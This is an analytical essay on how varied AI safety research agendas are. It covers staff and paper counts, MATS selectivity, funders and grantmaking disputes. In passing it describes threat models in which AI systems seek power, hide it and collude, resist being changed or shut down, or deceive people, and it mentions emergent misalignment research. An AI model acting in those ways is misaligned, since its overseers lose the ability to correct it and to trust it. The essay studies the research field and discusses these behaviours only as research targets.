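| Staff at safety organizations, 2025 | 16 | 5.1 | 2.9% |

The effective numbers mostly reflect how finely each count divides the field, so comparing them with one another would be misleading. Theory's share is easier to compare, and it stays between 1% and 3% even though the three counts have different weaknesses. The paper count is biased against conceptual work because conferences rarely publish the kind of argument that appears on the Alignment Forum. The staff count doesn't have this bias, but it assigns all of Anthropic's estimated 40 researchers to interpretability. It also puts a third of all staff under "miscellaneous", a category the table leaves out.

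In the staff count, the number of people working on agent foundations has fallen. MIRI's ten people drop out of the count in 2024, when MIRI stopped that research, leaving eight people at three organizations. One of the three is Orthogonal, a one-person organization that Leake started after Refine.

The whole technical safety field grew from about 300 full-time people in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. These totals leave out many academics who work on safety outside safety organizations. The count lists ten technical staff at CHAI, Russell's center, but a CHAI member thought there were about 18 and noted that many Chinese groups were missing.

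This evidence shows that either very few newcomers after 2022 wanted to do theory, or those who did found other work. It doesn't prove that the field was more varied in 2022, because nobody made a comparable count then.

### Do the agendas depend on the same assumptions?

Having many agendas gives little protection if they all fail together. Arb Research used a scale that Ngo devised to guess how difficult a version of the alignment problem each agenda targets. In the scale's worst case, AIs commonly seek power, hide this from the start and may work together. Thirteen of the agendas with staff estimates target that case and have about 450 people in total, compared with 400 on agendas that target the average case and 250 on those that target something in between.

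This counts against the charge that almost everyone has assumed the hard problem away. But iterative alignment is not placed on the scale, and according to the team's summary it relies on a long series of hopes, such as that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice and that dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment. A third of the 450 people also work on reverse-engineering neural networks. If that proves impossible, several other worst-case agendas that rely on reading a model's internal activity will be less likely to work too.

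The team also matched agendas to a list of core problems by David "davidad" Dalrymple, a researcher who works on provably safe AI. The website version, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, lists 24 agendas that might help with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six for corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that doesn't resist being changed or shut down. Five of those six have staff estimates, which add up to about 29 people. The sixth, agent foundations, has no estimate. Soares feared that the field would fail because too few people worked on the central problems. The 2025 numbers for corrigibility look much as he would have predicted, though someone who thinks present training methods will produce a cooperative AI won't find them alarming.

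Some of the small agendas start from a very different account of the problem. One, with about five people, holds that much of alignment's traditional difficulty comes from treating human values as separable from the practices and institutions people live in. Its researchers want to fit AI into those practices directly. Another, with between one and ten people, starts from the possibility that later AI will run on something other than today's hardware and mathematics, so that current interpretability tools will stop working. Shimi hoped Refine would produce radically different approaches like these, but both are so small that one person changing jobs could end them.

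Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has chapters on assessing risks and on developing trustworthy systems. The second covers specifying what a system is for, building it and verifying that it works as specified. This structure helps check that no stage of engineering has been forgotten. It is less useful for finding out whether researchers are working from different assumptions, because a team could work on every stage while holding a single view of how AI will go wrong.

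### Beliefs are more varied than projects

People who work on similar projects may still disagree about the problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how human-level AI might develop, what could go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer heard more disagreement with standard views than expected, and concluded that the field was more split on important questions than an outsider might think.

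Seventeen people are too few to estimate how common each view is, and experts may have had longer to develop doubts than the newcomers Shimi worried about. Still, if a shared course had led researchers to accept the same answers to the field's basic questions out of habit, there would probably be less disagreement two years later.

Arb Research ends its review with a remark by Abram Demski, one of the ELK contest's winners. Over a decade in the field, he had mostly seen research partners drift apart, as each pair eventually hit some deep disagreement of taste. Then, one spring, conversations with his usual colleagues changed, and it seemed to him that their separate explorations had led them to the same place. This is a healthier way to converge than taking the same course. When people start from different assumptions and reach the same idea, their agreement is some evidence for it. (Demski's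 colleagues had been talking to one another for years, so they weren't entirely separate witnesses.)

### MATS becomes harder to enter and more experimental

The most recent information about MATS comes from Kidd, who was arguing one side of a dispute. He called for many more new organizations in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), and several readers replied that programs like his were already filling the field with the wrong people.

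MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who finished the 2025 application. It accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. In 2022 the mix of agendas therefore depended mostly on who offered to mentor, but by 2026 it depended much more on whom MATS turned down.

A commenter with long experience choosing grant recipients thought that the typical scholar had become weaker with each recent cohort, and that half the scholars could no longer explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd thought this was wrong, replying that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores had all risen. But he thought the commenter was noticing a real shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas, and that the average scholar now spent far more time on experiments and less on reading about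 strategy than three years earlier. He considered this a good thing.

The commenter didn't accept the ratings as evidence. Mentors who mainly want machine-learning skill may give high ratings to scholars who have it, so a change of mentors could raise the average by itself. Suppose theorists give their scholars an average of 6 and experimenters give theirs 8. If the share of scholars mentored by experimenters rises from 50% to 80%, the average rises from 7 to 7.6, although no scholar has improved. Comparing each mentor's ratings over time would show whether this happened.

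Another commenter claimed that MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on real problems in technical alignment and replaced them with people working on easy ones. The earlier figures don't support a claim that strong. For winter 2024–25, MATS accepted 40% of mentor applicants in agency, which includes agent foundations, a higher rate than in interpretability but lower than in oversight and control. Theorists' share was shrinking mainly because so many other people had applied.

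Kidd also thought that Connectors, who link theory to experiments, had become a smaller fraction of each cohort, but that their number had generally risen because cohorts were larger and MATS used a measure of research diversity when it chose mentors. As a hypothetical example, if a program went from 6 Connectors among 30 scholars to 10 among 100, their share would halve, but the field would gain four more people per cohort who might start something new.

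If a new agenda needs only one determined person, the number of unusual projects matters more than their share of the field. But a falling share could hurt if an agenda needs colleagues, reviewers and a funder who understands it, because a grantmaker with 100 applications to read will have less time for the ten unusual ones.

BlueDot Impact now runs the introductory course that began as AGISF. If TAISI's near-copy reflects the current syllabus, the course no longer spends a week on agent foundations. Newcomers may therefore finish the standard course without meeting the theoretical side of the field, then apply to a program where most mentors run experiments.

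### Who pays for unusual agendas

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is by far the largest charitable funder of this research. Arb Research's review, which Open Philanthropy paid for, names it among the funders of 26 agendas. Of the 2,328 conference papers, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, ten the Long-Term Future Fund and eight the Future of Life Institute.

A single large funder can still pay for many kinds of work. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. But the number of areas a funder invites is only an upper limit on the variety of work it funds. If half the money were split equally between two of the 21 areas and the rest were spread evenly over the other 19, the effective number of areas would be about 7.

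Having other funders seems to matter most for the stranger agendas. ARIA, the British agency that Ammann joined, supports four of the agendas on the list:

- methods for proving that an AI's output meets a safety specification;
- Yoshua Bengio's plan for a "Scientist AI" that models the world without pursuing goals in it;
- the mathematical agenda that includes infra-Bayesianism;
- the attempt to fit AI into human practices and institutions.

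None of these is mainly about evaluating or interpreting today's language models. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, pays for work on proofs that a safety method would succeed given enough data and training. Five to ten people work on these proofs.

Theorists have some programs of their own. Iliad organizes conferences for researchers who approach alignment through mathematics and has held a residency with PIBBSS. Dovetail, which had about five people in 2025, has run a fellowship in agent foundations. These programs are small, and it is often unclear who would employ their graduates. Arb Research names a funder for each of the 12 agendas in evaluations but for only two of the nine in theory. Some of the blanks may be missing information, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference in funding.

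### Did grantmakers hold back new organizations?

A researcher with an unusual agenda may find no existing organization that wants it, so the supply of new organizations limits how varied the field can be. Kidd argued that grantmakers had restricted that supply, sometimes deliberately, by slowing the growth of young organizations. He traced this partly to an influential 2022 memo warning that rapid growth would dilute the field's quality. Frontier AI companies then grew two- or threefold each year without worrying much about dilution. He also thought that the field gave researchers more status, pay and access to advisors than it gave founders, and that calls for proposals technically allowed new organizations to apply but were plainly written for individual researchers.

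He told people who thought the field lacked enough good ideas to occupy more organizations that a shortage would be a reason for funders to pay for more attempts to find ideas, including contests, agenda incubators like Refine, and programs that look for neglected approaches. So in 2025 a leader of MATS was recommending much the same remedies that Shimi and ARC had tried in 2022. He didn't discuss how few new approaches those attempts had produced.

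Kidd admitted that he had less evidence than he wanted and that, as a founder, he had an interest in the conclusion. He named no organization that had lost funding this way. Two cases give his view some support, however. Simplex, which Adam Shai helped start, turned computational mechanics into a small research organization with about two people. Timaeus did the same for singular learning theory and has about eight. Both ideas came from outside the usual alignment reading, and each now has an organization that can hire people.

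The experienced grant evaluator thought growth could do lasting damage, because rejected applicants who believe the field owes them a place have a reason to game its filters. That makes every later decision less reliable, so a program can't just raise its standards after it has attracted many applicants. MATS's falling acceptance rate is consistent with this, but it would also have fallen if the program had only become better known. The commenter expected many young founders to end up building training environments to sell to AI companies. Kidd knew of two such startups with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that he thought had helped. The commenter replied that the business had only just become profitable and offered to bet that many more such startups would appear.

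This objection is more worrying for the variety of research than simple dilution is. If a field under pressure relies on what it can measure, such as coding scores and publications, it will favor agendas where those things are easy to show. The pattern in Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob would then begin at the application stage, before applicants had tried a problem.

### Explanations other than training

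The training programs are only one possible reason for the current variety of research agendas, and probably not the main one for the field as a whole. The conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. Over those years, language models became capable enough to show interesting misbehavior and cheap enough for students to experiment on. One resulting agenda studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior may start to behave badly in general. The agenda is very new, but it already has 10 to 50 people and a steady stream of papers, and researchers didn't need a mentor's theory of alignment to find it interesting.

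Courses and mentoring programs probably didn't cause most of the move toward experiments, because most of the papers seem to come from people unconnected with them. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a detectable link to a safety organization, program or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 (16%) did. The search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, and it couldn't detect whether an author had once taken a reading course. Even so, most of these authors probably came from ordinary machine-learning research and brought its interests with them. The largest topic from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it, was protecting models against inputs designed to fool them, which machine-learning researchers had studied for years.

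Each paper is already labeled with its topic and any known link to a safety organization, so a simple next step is to compare how the linked papers and the rest are spread across topics. If the spread is about the same, it will be hard to attribute the pattern to the safety community's training. If the linked papers are concentrated in fewer topics, training becomes a more likely explanation, as does the influence of the community's funders.

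Established researchers, who can't have picked up their interests from a beginner's course, have also moved toward work on existing models. Of the six mentors MATS announced for summer 2022, Arb Research lists four under such work. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, Barnes evaluates what models can do, Gao works on interpretability, and Armstrong works on training and steering models. Only Wentworth is listed under theory. Some of the four already did applied work in 2022, but Hubinger had been at MIRI, and Sam Marks made a similar move after the ELK contest. If mentors and newcomers were both responding to better models and better-paid jobs, their research would have become similar even if neither group had influenced the other.

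The effect of hiring on research agendas is hard to separate from the effect of cheap experiments because both favor the same skills. AI companies pay for most iterative alignment research, and they hire people who can run large experiments. They also affect work done elsewhere. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the conference papers but led only 42, so they often join projects that other groups lead. Comparing people who need a job soon with people who don't, such as tenured academics, could help separate the two effects. Cheap experiments should have moved both groups toward language models at about the same time, while hiring should mostly have moved the job seekers.

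If funding drives the choice of topic, work in the areas listed in a call for proposals should increase after the call is published, mainly among people who depend on grants. Research that companies or universities pay for should change less.

MATS led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organization. That is about 2% of all the safety papers but 8% of those with a known link to the safety community. MATS also created a rough natural experiment on how much a program affects its own graduates when it changed its mix of mentors and about halved interpretability's share of its scholars between winter 2023–24 and winter 2024–25. In a few years, someone could compare what the two cohorts are working on. If about twice as many people from the earlier cohort are still in interpretability, the choice of mentors had a lasting effect, either by teaching scholars an agenda or by admitting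 people who already liked it. If both cohorts have moved to the same mix of topics, the job market and the available models probably mattered more than what they learned in the program.
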